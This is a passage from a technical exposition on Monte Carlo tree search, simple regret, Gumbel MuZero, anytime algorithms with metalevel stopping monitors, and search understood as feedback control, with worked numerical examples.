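If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's visit share would differ from it by more than (*k* − 1)/(*k* + *N*). For a video game with 18 possible actions, this limit is 0.25 after 50 simulations but a much weaker 0.74 after five. Grill and colleagues therefore built a program that uses the exact solution instead of visit shares. They compared it with a reduced version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which learns its own model of the game. They trained each program eight times on the Atari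 game Ms. Pac-Man. The new program scored far higher with five simulations per step, but the scores were similar from about 24 simulations.

### Visiting the move that is furthest behind

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, turned this tracking into an explicit rule for nodes below the root. The program first computes a target share *π*′(*a*) for each move by raising the prior of moves with high estimated values and lowering that of moves with low ones. It then selects the move with the highest

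*π*′(*a*) − *N*(*a*)/(1 + Σ *N*(*b*)),

where *N*(*a*) is the move's number of visits and the sum covers all the moves at the node. Suppose three moves have targets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and have had 4, 3 and 1 visits. The denominator is 9.

| Move | Target share | Visits | Visits divided by 9 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 4 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
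| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

The program visits the third move, which has the lowest target but the largest shortfall. Danihelka and colleagues derived the rule by finding which visit would minimize the sum of squared gaps between shares and targets. Here the sum would be 0.005 after a visit to the third move, 0.012 after the first and 0.032 after the second.

The rule acts on the gap between a move's actual and desired shares of the trials, much as a thermostat responds to a temperature difference, although the desired shares change as results come in. A program could instead pick moves at random, using the desired shares as probabilities, but that would add noise to the value estimates. In 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues found only a small benefit from the new rule.

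### Simulated losses and real ones

Hay and colleagues object that UCT applies a bandit algorithm to a task that isn't a bandit problem. A gambler loses money on every trial of a poor arm, but simulating a game with a poor move only takes time, and about as much as simulating one with a good move. Statisticians call this kind of task a selection problem, in which one uses resources to gather evidence about several options and then chooses one.

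The appropriate measure for a selection problem is simple regret, the expected loss from the final choice alone. If two moves have true win rates of 60% and 50%, ten trials of the weaker one add an average of one lost game to the cumulative regret. The simple regret is zero if the program then plays the better move and 0.1 if it plays the other, regardless of what happened in the simulations. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating cumulative regret as the right measure when the trials themselves have real-world consequences, as they would for a doctor testing treatments on patients.

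Minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret. To keep cumulative regret low, UCB1 tries an inferior move only about ln *t* times in *t* trials. The chance that a move's average is misleading falls exponentially with the number of times it is tried, so under UCB1 it falls only as a power of *t*. A program that tests all moves in rotation gives each one a fixed fraction of the trials, so its chance of error eventually falls exponentially in *t*. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved both rates in 2011. But these are long-run results, and Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, note that in practice UCB1 seems to have lower simple regret than sampling all moves equally, which gives many trials to hopeless moves.

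UCT inherits the slower rate when it searches a whole tree. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) achieved an exponential rate with the BRUE algorithm, which uses different parts of each simulation for different purposes.

Hay and colleagues propose ranking root moves by their value of information, which is the value of computation before subtracting any cost. In games such as Go the program usually lacks the probabilities to calculate this, so they use an upper limit that holds for any payoffs between 0 and 1. For a move that is currently behind, the limit is proportional to

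(1 − *x̄*₁)/*n* × exp(−1.37 *d*² *n*),

where *x̄*₁ is the leader's average, *d* is the gap between the two averages and *n* is the number of trials the move has had. The first factor reflects how much the program could gain by switching and how little one more trial shifts an average over many. The exponential limits the chance that the order of the two moves is wrong. For the leader itself, the second-best average replaces 1 − *x̄*₁, and *d* is the gap to that move.

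UCB1 and the value-of-information rule distribute a long series of trials quite differently. Suppose the averages of two moves stay at 0.6 and 0.5. By the time the better move has had 1,000 trials, UCB1 has given the other about 300, and the value-of-information rule has given it about 985. The value-of-information rule tries the weaker move this often because those trials could still show that it is better, while more trials of the leader would mostly confirm its lead.

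UCB1 also has no stopping rule, because bandit theory assumes an endless series of trials. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible symptom of this. The paper applied AlphaZero-style search to a language model solving a math problem, with each reasoning step as a move. The search backtracked excessively, even from steps with an estimated value of 1.0. The paper names the exploration bonus as the suspected cause, but the settings were not varied much to test this, because one tree could use 20 million tokens, or about $100 of computing.

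### Why no separate score for each option is enough

UCB1 scores each arm using that arm's average payoff, its number of trials, and the total number of trials. For true bandit problems, a theorem by John Gittins justifies this general approach. If the arms are independent and payoffs are discounted by a constant factor per trial, the optimal policy is an index policy, which calculates one number for each arm from that arm's state alone and plays the arm with the highest number.

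No such theorem holds for selection problems. In Hay and colleagues' example with three options, changing the known option's value reverses the ranking of the two unknown ones. An index cannot reproduce this reversal, because one option's index cannot depend on another option's value. The first unknown option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and learning either value reduces utility by 0.2.

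Suppose the known option is worth 1 and the program examines the second option. Half the time it finds a value of 1.75 and stops. Otherwise it finds 0.25 and does best to examine the first option too, which yields 1.05 on average after the deduction for that examination. The average of 1.75 and 1.05 is 1.40, or 1.20 after deducting 0.20 for examining the second option. Starting with the first option instead gives only 1.14.

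If the known option is worth 0, the program has a much worse fallback after finding 0.25 in the second option. Examining the first option is then worth only 0.675, so starting with the second gives 1.01, compared with 1.05 for starting with the first.

### Tests with 25 options and on the Go board

In the test with 25 options where the blinkered policy did best, Hay and colleagues also included UCB1 with a good stopping rule. It still did worse, so poor stopping was not its only weakness. In a second test with 25 options, they gave every policy the same fixed number of simulations, between 200 and 2,000, and averaged the results over 10,000 problems. UCB1's simple regret was always considerably higher than that of the value-of-information rules. Since stopping played no part in this test, the difference must come from which options each rule tested.

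They then modified Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, to use the value-of-information rule at the root and UCT at all other nodes. The modified program played 9×9 Go against Pachi's ordinary UCT version, with 1,000 games per setting. At 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 100 points on the Elo scale that chess players use. Chance would explain a deviation of only a few percentage points from 50%.

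This result does not isolate the effect of how simulations were chosen, because the modified program also changed when to stop. It stopped early when the value of information fell below a threshold that Hay and colleagues had tuned in trial matches, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. Pachi could also save simulations, but it used its original stopping rule. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, the saved simulations helped little.

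Tolpin and Shimony had tried simpler changes. One rule, ½-greedy, gives half the trials to the move that looks best so far and divides the rest among the other moves. Another replaces the logarithm in UCB1 with a square root, which makes the bonus grow faster. In 10,000 random problems with 32 arms, at least one of the two beat UCB1 at every number of trials. When these rules chose moves at the root of a search tree and UCT chose them below, they also did better than plain UCT on random trees and in a sailing problem, where a boat must find the quickest route in changing wind. A crude version of the value-of-information rule did better still in the tree tests.

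UCT's popularity is not strong evidence against these findings. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman (2013) reviewed the systems that had made UCT famous and found that all of them combined it with other techniques for estimating the value of moves. The Go program MoGo, for example, pooled results for the same move across many later positions. With this technique, MoGo played best when the exploration bonus was set to zero. Domshlak and Feldman conclude that the additions accounted for most of the success and that many later researchers adopted UCT because others had.

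### Why the root differs from the rest of the tree

The objection applies less well below the root. The program needs to identify the best move at the root, but at lower nodes it only needs a good estimate of the position's value to pass upward. Hay and colleagues accept this difference and offer nothing better than UCT for these nodes.

Cumulative regret matters there because UCT uses the average result at a node as the node's value. In the example with two replies to A, a good opponent would hold the program to a win rate of 0.2. If the program splits 100 trials equally between the replies, A's average is 0.5. If 90 trials go to the stronger reply, the average is 0.26. The remaining error of 0.06 equals the cumulative regret per trial at the opponent's node. Every trial of the weaker reply therefore distorts the estimate that the root uses.

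A program could avoid this distortion by passing the value of the best reply found so far up the tree instead of the average. Kocsis and Szepesvári tried this with even sampling, and it made more errors than averaging did, although it would eventually have found the right move. This is probably because the best of several averages is often due to luck when each is based on only a few games.

UCT is still not ideal below the root. Tolpin and Shimony point out that learning that the best move is worse than expected may change the decision, while learning that it is even better is of little use. The UCB1 bonus does not distinguish between these cases. Tuisov treats UCT's bonuses as approximations to the value of computation. That value is difficult to estimate in a tree because a simulation that cannot change the choice at the root may still add a node from which later simulations can change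 it.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) extends the value of computation below the root. Its example has two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The amounts are unknown and follow the same distribution, and a visitor may enter one room and take one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor has to choose a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside the boxes after entering. For example, if the amounts are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, the best of two boxes holds $67 on average and the best of five $83.

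The static value of a move in a game is its value if the program does no more computing before it makes the next few moves. Its dynamic value is its value if the program first resolves all its uncertainty about the positions those moves lead to. The true value, given limited further computing, lies between the two. Sezener and Dayan's programs choose the simulation with the largest expected increase in the best static or dynamic value at the root. They use this method in the top few levels of the tree and UCT below.

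Sezener and Dayan's first test used trees with 128 unknown payoffs at the bottom and at most 128 simulations. The static version did best when payoffs were correlated, partly because only its probability model took the correlation into account. When payoffs were independent, it tied for best with a Bayesian variant of UCT. In the second test, a small version of peg solitaire, the static version did best with few simulations. With many, the dynamic version matched the best competing method. Both versions need so much calculation to choose each simulation that Sezener and Dayan recommend them only where the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

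### Eliminating moves at the root

Danihelka and colleagues explicitly adopted the argument for minimizing simple regret at the root. Their program, Gumbel MuZero, randomly draws a set of moves according to the network's prior, without repeats, and then narrows the set by Sequential Halving. This method divides a fixed number of simulations into rounds, tests the remaining moves equally in each round, and then removes half of them. With 16 moves and 200 simulations, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations, in which each remaining move gets about 3, 6, 12 and then 25 more trials.

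Because of the random draw, the program sometimes tests unlikely moves. Suppose a network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has a value of 1 while the others have a value of 0. Choosing moves according to the network's probabilities gives an average value of 0.2, but a program that tests only the two most likely moves always gets 0.

In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations per move on the full-size board, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. The two-simulation result provides little evidence about simple regret, however, because a search that short has almost no candidate moves to eliminate. Danihelka and colleagues attribute the gain at small budgets mainly to how the program draws moves and uses the prior in the final choice.

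Recent work still treats the root separately from the rest of the tree. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses Sequential Halving at the root and a different rule below it to guide an exact optimization solver, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies Gumbel search to continuous actions. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) defines the task of tree search as minimizing simple regret at the root with a fixed number of simulations. Recent work is also moving away from the bandit interpretation below the root. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes Gumbel search as repeatedly improving a policy inside the tree to improve the policy outside it.

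## Anytime algorithms and the decision to stop

An anytime algorithm returns some answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve the longer it runs. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, always has a best move so far, so a player can stop it after a thousand simulations or a million. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" in 1988. Eric Horvitz had begun work in 1987 on flexible computation, which is essentially the same idea. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* describes anytime procedures for two standard problems, multiplying a sequence of matrices and finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

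An anytime algorithm does not determine how long it should run. A second program can make that decision, often using only the quality of the current answer, the time used so far and an estimate of future progress.

### Quality against time

The performance profile of an algorithm is the expected quality of its answer as a function of running time. Suppose the profile is 1 − e^(−*t*) after *t* seconds, where 1 is a perfect answer, and each second costs 0.2 in the same units. The net value of stopping at time *t* is then

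1 − e^(−*t*) − 0.2*t*.

It is highest when the rate of improvement, e^(−*t*), has fallen to the cost of time, 0.2. This happens at *t* = ln 5, or about 1.6 seconds.

| Running time (seconds) | Quality | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The answer at three seconds is much better than the one at 1.6 seconds, but not by enough to pay for the wait.

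*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) calls a utility "time-separable" if, as here, it is the value of the answer minus a penalty that depends only on time. The case of the patient who may need a ventilator does not have this form, because Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay harms her only if she is in respiratory failure. In the invented figures used earlier, the ventilator was the better choice above a 0.3 probability of failure. If a delay cuts the value of treating a failing patient from 70 to 35, the threshold rises to 0.46. A program whose estimate stayed at 0.4 would recommend the ventilator before the delay and advise against it afterward.

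### Algorithms that need a deadline in advance

A contract algorithm is guaranteed to give a good answer only if its running time is set in advance and it gets all of that time. For example, a route planner given ten seconds might divide the map into squares so small that the search takes the full ten seconds, and have no route at all if someone stops it after six. An interruptible algorithm does not need its running time set in advance.

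Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The program runs the contract algorithm for 1 second, then from scratch for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. If interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run it has completed. These runs end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. An interruption is worst just before a run ends. Just before 31 seconds, for example, the program has only the answer from its 8-second run, so it has been running for almost 3.9 times as long as that answer needed.

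Just before the run of length 2^(*k*+1) ends, almost 2^(*k*+2) − 1 seconds have passed and the longest completed run took 2^*k* seconds. The elapsed time is always less than four times the length of the longest completed run. A processor four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing the deadline, as long as the interruption comes after the first run.

Doubling the length of each run gives the lowest worst ratio of any constant growth rate. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches *b*²/(*b* − 1), which is 4 for *b* = 2 and 4.5 for both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved in 1999 that no schedule on a single processor can achieve a worst ratio below 4.

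The schedule in this construction is open-loop, meaning the run lengths do not depend on the answers the runs produce. It still guards against a deadline that could fall at any time.

### When watching the algorithm helps

The simplest way to choose a stopping time, called fixed allocation, is to calculate it from the performance profile before the run and not change it. This is open-loop control of the running time. Monitoring is the closed-loop alternative, in which a program checks the algorithm's progress during the run and decides each time whether to continue.

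The gain from monitoring depends on how much individual runs vary, which the average profile does not show. If quality follows 1 − e^(−*t*) exactly on every problem, a monitor only measures values that the program could have calculated beforehand. It stops at 1.6 seconds, as fixed allocation does, and gains nothing.

Another algorithm might produce worthless answers until it suddenly finds a perfect one, with a 1 − e^(−*t*) chance of having found it by time *t*. Its average quality at each time is the same as before, so it has the same profile, and the best fixed running time is still 1.6 seconds, for a net value of 0.48. A monitor can do much better by stopping as soon as the perfect answer appears. Until then it continues, because the prospects are as good as they were at the start. Finding the answer takes one second on average, so the average net value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.

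Hansen and Zilberstein agree that fixed allocation works well when there is little uncertainty about how fast answers will improve or how urgent they will become. But they note that the rate of improvement commonly varies in AI problems.

### A monitor that plans ahead

Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor uses a more detailed profile, which gives the probability that an answer of quality *q* will have quality *q*′ after a further interval Δ*t*. To build it, they divide quality and time into a limited number of levels and run the algorithm on many sample problems. The monitor then has to choose, for each quality and time, between the utility *U*(*q*, *t*) of stopping and the expected value of continuing:

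*V*(*q*, *t*) = max { *U*(*q*, *t*), Σ Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) }

Deciding when to stop is a small metalevel decision process with two actions and a state of two numbers. The program solves it by dynamic programming, working backward from the longest allowed running time. The amount of computation grows with the number of time steps and with the square of the number of quality levels. The program does this computation before the algorithm starts, so during the run the monitor only looks up "stop" or "continue" in a table.

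A myopic monitor is simpler. It continues only if the next interval alone is expected to add more value than the delay takes away. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that it is optimal if the myopic calculation takes negligible time and if continuing, once it no longer looks worthwhile, never does again. The second condition is guaranteed when returns diminish and the rate of loss from delay never falls. The smooth example meets this condition, and a myopic monitor that checks every tenth of a second also stops at 1.6 seconds.

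The myopic rule fails when progress comes after a flat stretch, because it stops during that stretch. Horvitz and John Breese encountered this problem in an algorithm for calculating probabilities in a network, where the expected improvement was flat in the near term and substantial later. The full calculation includes the later improvement, provided that it can be predicted from current quality and time.

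### The price of each check

Checking progress can itself take time, since the program may have to work out how good the current answer is. In the example with the sudden discovery, suppose that each check costs 0.05 and the program checks every *d* seconds. Each round costs 0.2*d* + 0.05 and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*d*), so the net value is

1 − (0.2*d* + 0.05)/(1 − e^(−*d*)).

Checking every tenth of a second brings this down to 0.26, far below the 0.48 from not checking. The best interval is about 0.63 seconds, which gives 0.62. If each check took away more than 0.13, the program should run for 1.6 seconds without checking.

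Hansen and Zilberstein extend their monitor to handle this trade-off. For each quality and time, the extended policy specifies how much longer to run the algorithm and whether to check or stop then. In the example, the interval never changes because a failed check leaves the program where it began. In general, the policy can check rarely while little is likely to happen and more often when the decision is close.

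The same trade-off arises for machines that act in the world. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) places an agent's options on a continuum from open-loop plans, which involve no sensing, to sensing after every action. When sensing has a cost, the best strategy usually lies in between. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) used dynamic programming to find a rule for monitoring a task that must meet a deadline. Without a model of the task, a program could learn the same rule by temporal-difference methods, which repeatedly adjust each prediction toward the next one.

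This is unusually direct support for the view that search is control. The same mathematics determines when to check on a robot partway through its plan and when to check on a calculation partway to its answer. In both cases, feedback is a reading that takes some resources to obtain and affects whether the process continues.

### Measuring quality without knowing the best answer

A monitor, like the program with three moves, often has no set point to compare its readings with. In the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the length of the current tour is easy to read but isn't enough to judge how good the tour is. Hansen and Zilberstein imagine two problems whose shortest tours have lengths of 100 and 250. A tour of length 260 is nearly optimal in the second problem but very poor in the first.

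Dividing the tour's length by the shortest possible length would put both problems on one scale, but the shortest length is what the search is trying to find. Monitors therefore use substitutes, such as a lower bound on that length. One lower bound is the total length of the shortest network of roads that joins all the cities, since no round trip can be shorter. If this network has length 80 and the current tour has length 100, the estimated quality is 0.8. The tour might still be the best one, so the monitor's reading can show a gap even when the search has reached its goal, which a working thermostat's reading wouldn't do.

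### Predicting progress during the run

Building a performance profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and doing so again if the algorithm or the computer changes. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) replaces the profile with a curve fitted to the current run. About every tenth of a second, a monitor records the quality of the latest answer, fits a curve that flattens out over time, and extends it forward. The monitor lets the algorithm continue as long as some future point on the curve has a higher utility than the current answer, after allowing for the time needed to reach it.

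They tested this on traveling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, using the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, which improves a tour by swapping parts of it. On average, the new monitor lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the achievable utility by stopping at the wrong time, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic-programming monitor. Myopic versions lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with a profile prepared in advance.

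Curve fitting could beat a policy with a proof of optimality because the proof assumes that the profile is correct. A profile describes the average over many problems. Svegliato and colleagues point out that this average may not fit the problem at hand, that dividing quality and time into a few levels loses information, and that the computer's speed can vary. Feedback from the current run can correct for some of this.

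They also ran the monitor on a small wheeled robot whose planner gradually found safer paths through an office cluttered with boxes. The robot drove dangerously between the boxes when delay was heavily penalized, but planned for longer and avoided them entirely when the penalty was small. In simulations of this task, even the myopic version with the fitted curve did nearly as well as the full one, because the planner's improvements steadily shrank as it ran.

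### Learning when to stop

In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2020), Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein had the monitor learn its policy by trial and error. After each interval in which the algorithm continues, the monitor receives a reward equal to the change in utility, which may be negative. It receives no reward for stopping. The rewards add up to the total change in utility over the run, so the policy that collects the most reward stops at the best time.

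The learned monitor was trained on 5,000 problems of each kind and compared with the dynamic-programming monitor, whose profile came from 2,000 problems solved to completion. One version of the learned monitor stored a separate estimate for each combination of quality and time. Another built its estimates from smooth wave-shaped functions, so learning about one combination also changed its estimates for similar ones. The table gives the range of average losses for each type of problem.

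| Problem | Dynamic programming | Learned, separate entries | Learned, smooth functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman | 9–15% | 9–26% | 2–7% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 3–6% | 14–18% | 1–3% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 4–7% | 3–4% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Planning a robot's path | 11–12% | 4–7% | 2–3% |

The learned monitor with separate entries did worse than dynamic programming on all the scheduling problems and on nearly all the traveling salesman problems. The smooth version did better in almost every case and adapted to a change in the number of cities within 1,000 further problems. The losses can be compared only within each study, since the dynamic-programming monitor lost a few percent on traveling salesman problems in 2018 and around 10% on problems of similar size in 2020.

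The algorithms in the first three rows search in very different ways. Lin–Kernighan rearranges one tour, a genetic algorithm evolves a population of schedules, and simulated annealing makes random changes to an assignment. All three had the same kind of monitor, and it did not affect which tour, schedule or assignment the algorithm tried next. Deciding when to stop is therefore separable from deciding what to examine, and feedback can control stopping well even when the choice of what to examine uses no feedback.

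### Monitoring against a fixed schedule

Both studies by Svegliato and colleagues compare monitors with one another but not with a fixed running time. Budd and colleagues make this comparison for robots that alternate between planning and moving. Their simplest controller always divides its time between the two in the same ratio. They tried a range of ratios and compared the best with the controller that had learned when to plan.

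On the racetrack with a possible obstacle, the best fixed ratio had an excess cost 51% higher than the learned controller's. When the learned controller could not trade speed for quality in the planner's search, its excess cost rose by 18%, but the best fixed ratio's was still about 28% higher. The learned controller planned for longer when the obstacle was present, and it did this extra planning after reaching the obstacle.

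Another learned controller, which adjusted its planning time to the problem but could plan only at the start, did no better in the radioactive area than the best fixed ratio, to within the statistical uncertainty. It could take account of the radiation at its starting point but could not delay planning until it reached a safer place. On one run, the controller that could plan along the way planned for four steps at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, planned for longer there, and then paused only once more in a journey of 80 steps.

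The 18% also shows a limit to separating the two decisions. An algorithm that may have to stop soon should look for a decent answer quickly, while one with plenty of time can explore lines that take longer to lead to good answers. A monitor that can only stop the search cannot adjust it in this way.

### Deciding how many answers to ask for

The same decision arises when a program asks a language model one question several times and returns the most common answer. Each answer takes computing time, and asking a fixed number of times wastes some of it on easy questions. A rule that runs outside the model can determine after each answer whether to ask again.

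One such rule stops as soon as one answer is two ahead of the other. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model independently gives the right one 70% of the time. A lead of two is possible only after an even number of answers, so the answers can be considered in pairs. The two answers in a pair agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which ends the process. If they differ, the count is level again. The rule therefore needs 2/0.58, or about 3.4, answers on average, and is right with probability 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. Always taking the majority of five answers is right 83.7% of the time. Stopping based on the answers so far is thus slightly more accurate and uses 31% fewer answers on average.

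| Chance that each answer is right | Accuracy with five answers | Accuracy with a lead of two | Average number of answers with a lead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 55% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4 |

The rule generates more answers when the model is uncertain, without needing to be given the difficulty of each question. On the easiest questions, it is slightly less accurate but uses less than half the computation.

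A more cautious rule keeps a belief state about how often the model gives each of two answers. It starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, and it stops once the leading answer is more than 95% likely to be the one the model would give more often in the long run. It stops at four answers to none, six to one or eight to two, so each of the first two disagreements raises the required lead by one.

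In the last row of the table, the model is wrong nine times out of ten, yet the first rule stops almost as quickly as it does on the easiest questions. The second rule would be just as unreliable here, because both rules measure how much the answers agree, and agreement is a good guide to correctness only when the model is right more often than not. A better stopping rule would save computing on such a question but could not make the answer correct.

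Neither rule affects what the model writes. The model produces each answer without access to the earlier answers or their count, so generation is open-loop even though feedback determines how many answers there will be. In the training method of De Sabbata and colleagues, by contrast, the model itself learns how long to reason.

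## The case that search is feedback control

A monitor that decides when to stop controls only how long a search runs, but feedback can also control what the search examines next. A search that chooses each candidate by correcting the last one based on its result works much like a missile steering toward its target. Psychologists and computer scientists described problem solving this way around 1960, and control engineers have since proved theorems about it.

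### Testing, operating and reducing differences

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that the basic unit of behavior is a feedback loop, not a reflex. They called the loop test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. Someone hammering a nail first tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, the person operates by hitting the nail, then tests again. The loop exits when the nail is flush. Loops can contain other loops. Hitting the nail consists of one loop that lifts the hammer until it is up and another that brings it down until it strikes.

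The loop works like a thermostat, except that it ends once the test succeeds. Trial-and-error search has the same form. Someone with a bunch of keys tries one in a lock, tests whether it turns, and tries another if it doesn't. But a failed attempt doesn't show which of the remaining keys to try next, so feedback controls only when this search stops.

Means-ends analysis adds a rule for choosing the next step. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built it into the General Problem Solver, a program they wrote in the late 1950s. The program compares its current situation with the goal, finds a difference between them, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and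 driving reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes a new goal, and the parent contacts a repair shop.

Here the goal acts as a set point, and the program must be able to measure its distance from the goal. But a rule that only ever reduces that distance can fail. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In every solution, two people have to come back together at some point, so the number on the far bank falls from four to two.

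### From past results to the next candidate

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, gave a definition of search that covers most methods that learn about a problem only by evaluating candidates. After *m* evaluations, the algorithm has a list of the points it has examined and their costs:

*d* = (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ)

The algorithm is a function that takes this list and returns a point not yet on it. Control engineers call a function from past observations to the next action a feedback law. The thermostat follows a simple one that uses little more than the latest temperature reading.

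Simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms fit this definition even though they make random choices, because a computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound because it uses the costs of incomplete candidates. For example, a branch-and-bound route planner abandons a partial route once it is longer than the best complete route found so far.

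The definition also includes functions that ignore the costs, such as one that examines the points in alphabetical order. Such an algorithm runs open-loop, like the program that tested its three moves in rotation. Every search that fits the definition is therefore a controller in the broad sense, but not all of them use feedback.

Wolpert and Macready also proved that using the costs as feedback has no value on average over all possible problems. Suppose there are three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. An algorithm that always examines the first two points finds a cost of 0 in six of the eight. An algorithm that uses the cost of the first point to choose the next one also finds a 0 in six of the eight, whatever rule it uses, because over the full set of problems the cost of one point carries no information about the others.

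Most problems that people want to solve have more structure. Suppose nine points lie in a line and the value at each is its distance from the best one. An algorithm that uses feedback can examine the point at one end, read the distance and go straight to the best point, so it needs at most two evaluations. An algorithm that examines the points in a fixed order finds the best one within two evaluations in only two of the nine possible cases. A thermostat also depends on a regularity, since it would be useless if burning gas cooled the room as often as it warmed it.

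### Steering a belief state

Toussaint (2014), in *The Bayesian Search Game*, replaced the list of past results with a belief state that assigns a probability to every function the search might be optimizing. Toussaint describes efficient search as navigating through belief states toward a goal, such as certainty about where the optimum is.

The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The hidden state is the function, each action is the choice of a point, and each observation is the function's value at that point. As in the metalevel decision processes described earlier, an optimal policy chooses each action from the belief state. The best possible search is therefore a feedback controller of its own belief state. However, Toussaint notes that computing this controller is infeasible in most relevant cases. Practical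 programs only approximate it.

Control engineers face a similar problem when they don't fully understand the machine they control. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for control in which each action both steers a system and reveals how it works. Suppose a machine's output is *b* times its input, where *b* is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is an output of 1 in each of two rounds, and the penalty in each round is the square of the error. An input of *u* in the first round has an expected penalty of 1 + *u*². A controller that considers only the current round therefore chooses 0, learns nothing about *b*, and chooses 0 again, for a total penalty of 2. An input of 0.1 raises the first penalty to 1.01 but reveals *b*, so the controller can hit the target exactly in the second round, for a total penalty of 1.01.

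Considering only the next result is also a mistake in search. Toussaint gave programs ten evaluations to find the highest point of a random smooth curve, and scored them by the last point they evaluated. A program that always chose the point with the highest expected value finished 0.632 below the top on average. One that always chose the most uncertain point finished only 0.0015 below, because it had learned the shape of the curve before its final choice.

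Another of Toussaint's tests allowed only two evaluations. The programs were given the height of each curve at −0.9, 0 and 0.9, which was always zero. Most rules evaluated first at −0.45 or 0.45, where the height was most uncertain. A rule that planned both evaluations together chose a point at about 0.05, where the curve was sure to be close to zero. This point was a poor candidate for the highest point, but its height revealed the slope at the center, which gave information about both sides. Over 10,000 curves, this rule finished an average of 0.0095 below the curve's highest point, compared with 0.0116 for the rules that started at the most uncertain point. Toussaint had to construct the case specially to get this difference, and regards the small gain as an argument against this kind of planning, which took orders of magnitude more computation.

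Toussaint's game is a special case of dual control. Feldbaum's controller is penalized for bad outputs while it is learning, but the game has no penalty for low points sampled during the search.

### The gradient as an error signal

A belief state does not provide a set point. Control engineers have an account of iterative optimization that does.

Gradient descent looks for the minimum of a function by repeatedly moving downhill. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which for a function of one variable is the slope, and subtracts a fixed multiple of it from the current point. This multiple is the step size. For example, 2(*x* − 3)² has its minimum at 3, and its gradient is 4(*x* − 3). With a step size of 0.1 and a start at 0, the search proceeds as follows:

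| Step | *x* | Gradient | Next change in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −7.2 | +0.72 |
| 2 | 1.92 | −4.32 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 2.35 | −2.59 | +0.26 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance. The algorithm acts as a controller. It measures the gradient, compares it with a set point of zero, and corrects *x* in proportion to the error. The step size is the controller's gain, the strength of its response to a given error. As with other controllers, too high a gain makes the search unstable. With a step size of 0.5, the search jumps back and forth between 0 and 6 forever. With 0.6, it goes from 0 to 7.2, −2.9 and 11.2, moving further away each time.

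Unlike the monitor for the traveling salesman problem, gradient descent can measure its error without being given the location of the minimum or the function's value there, because the gradient of a smooth function is always zero at its minimum.

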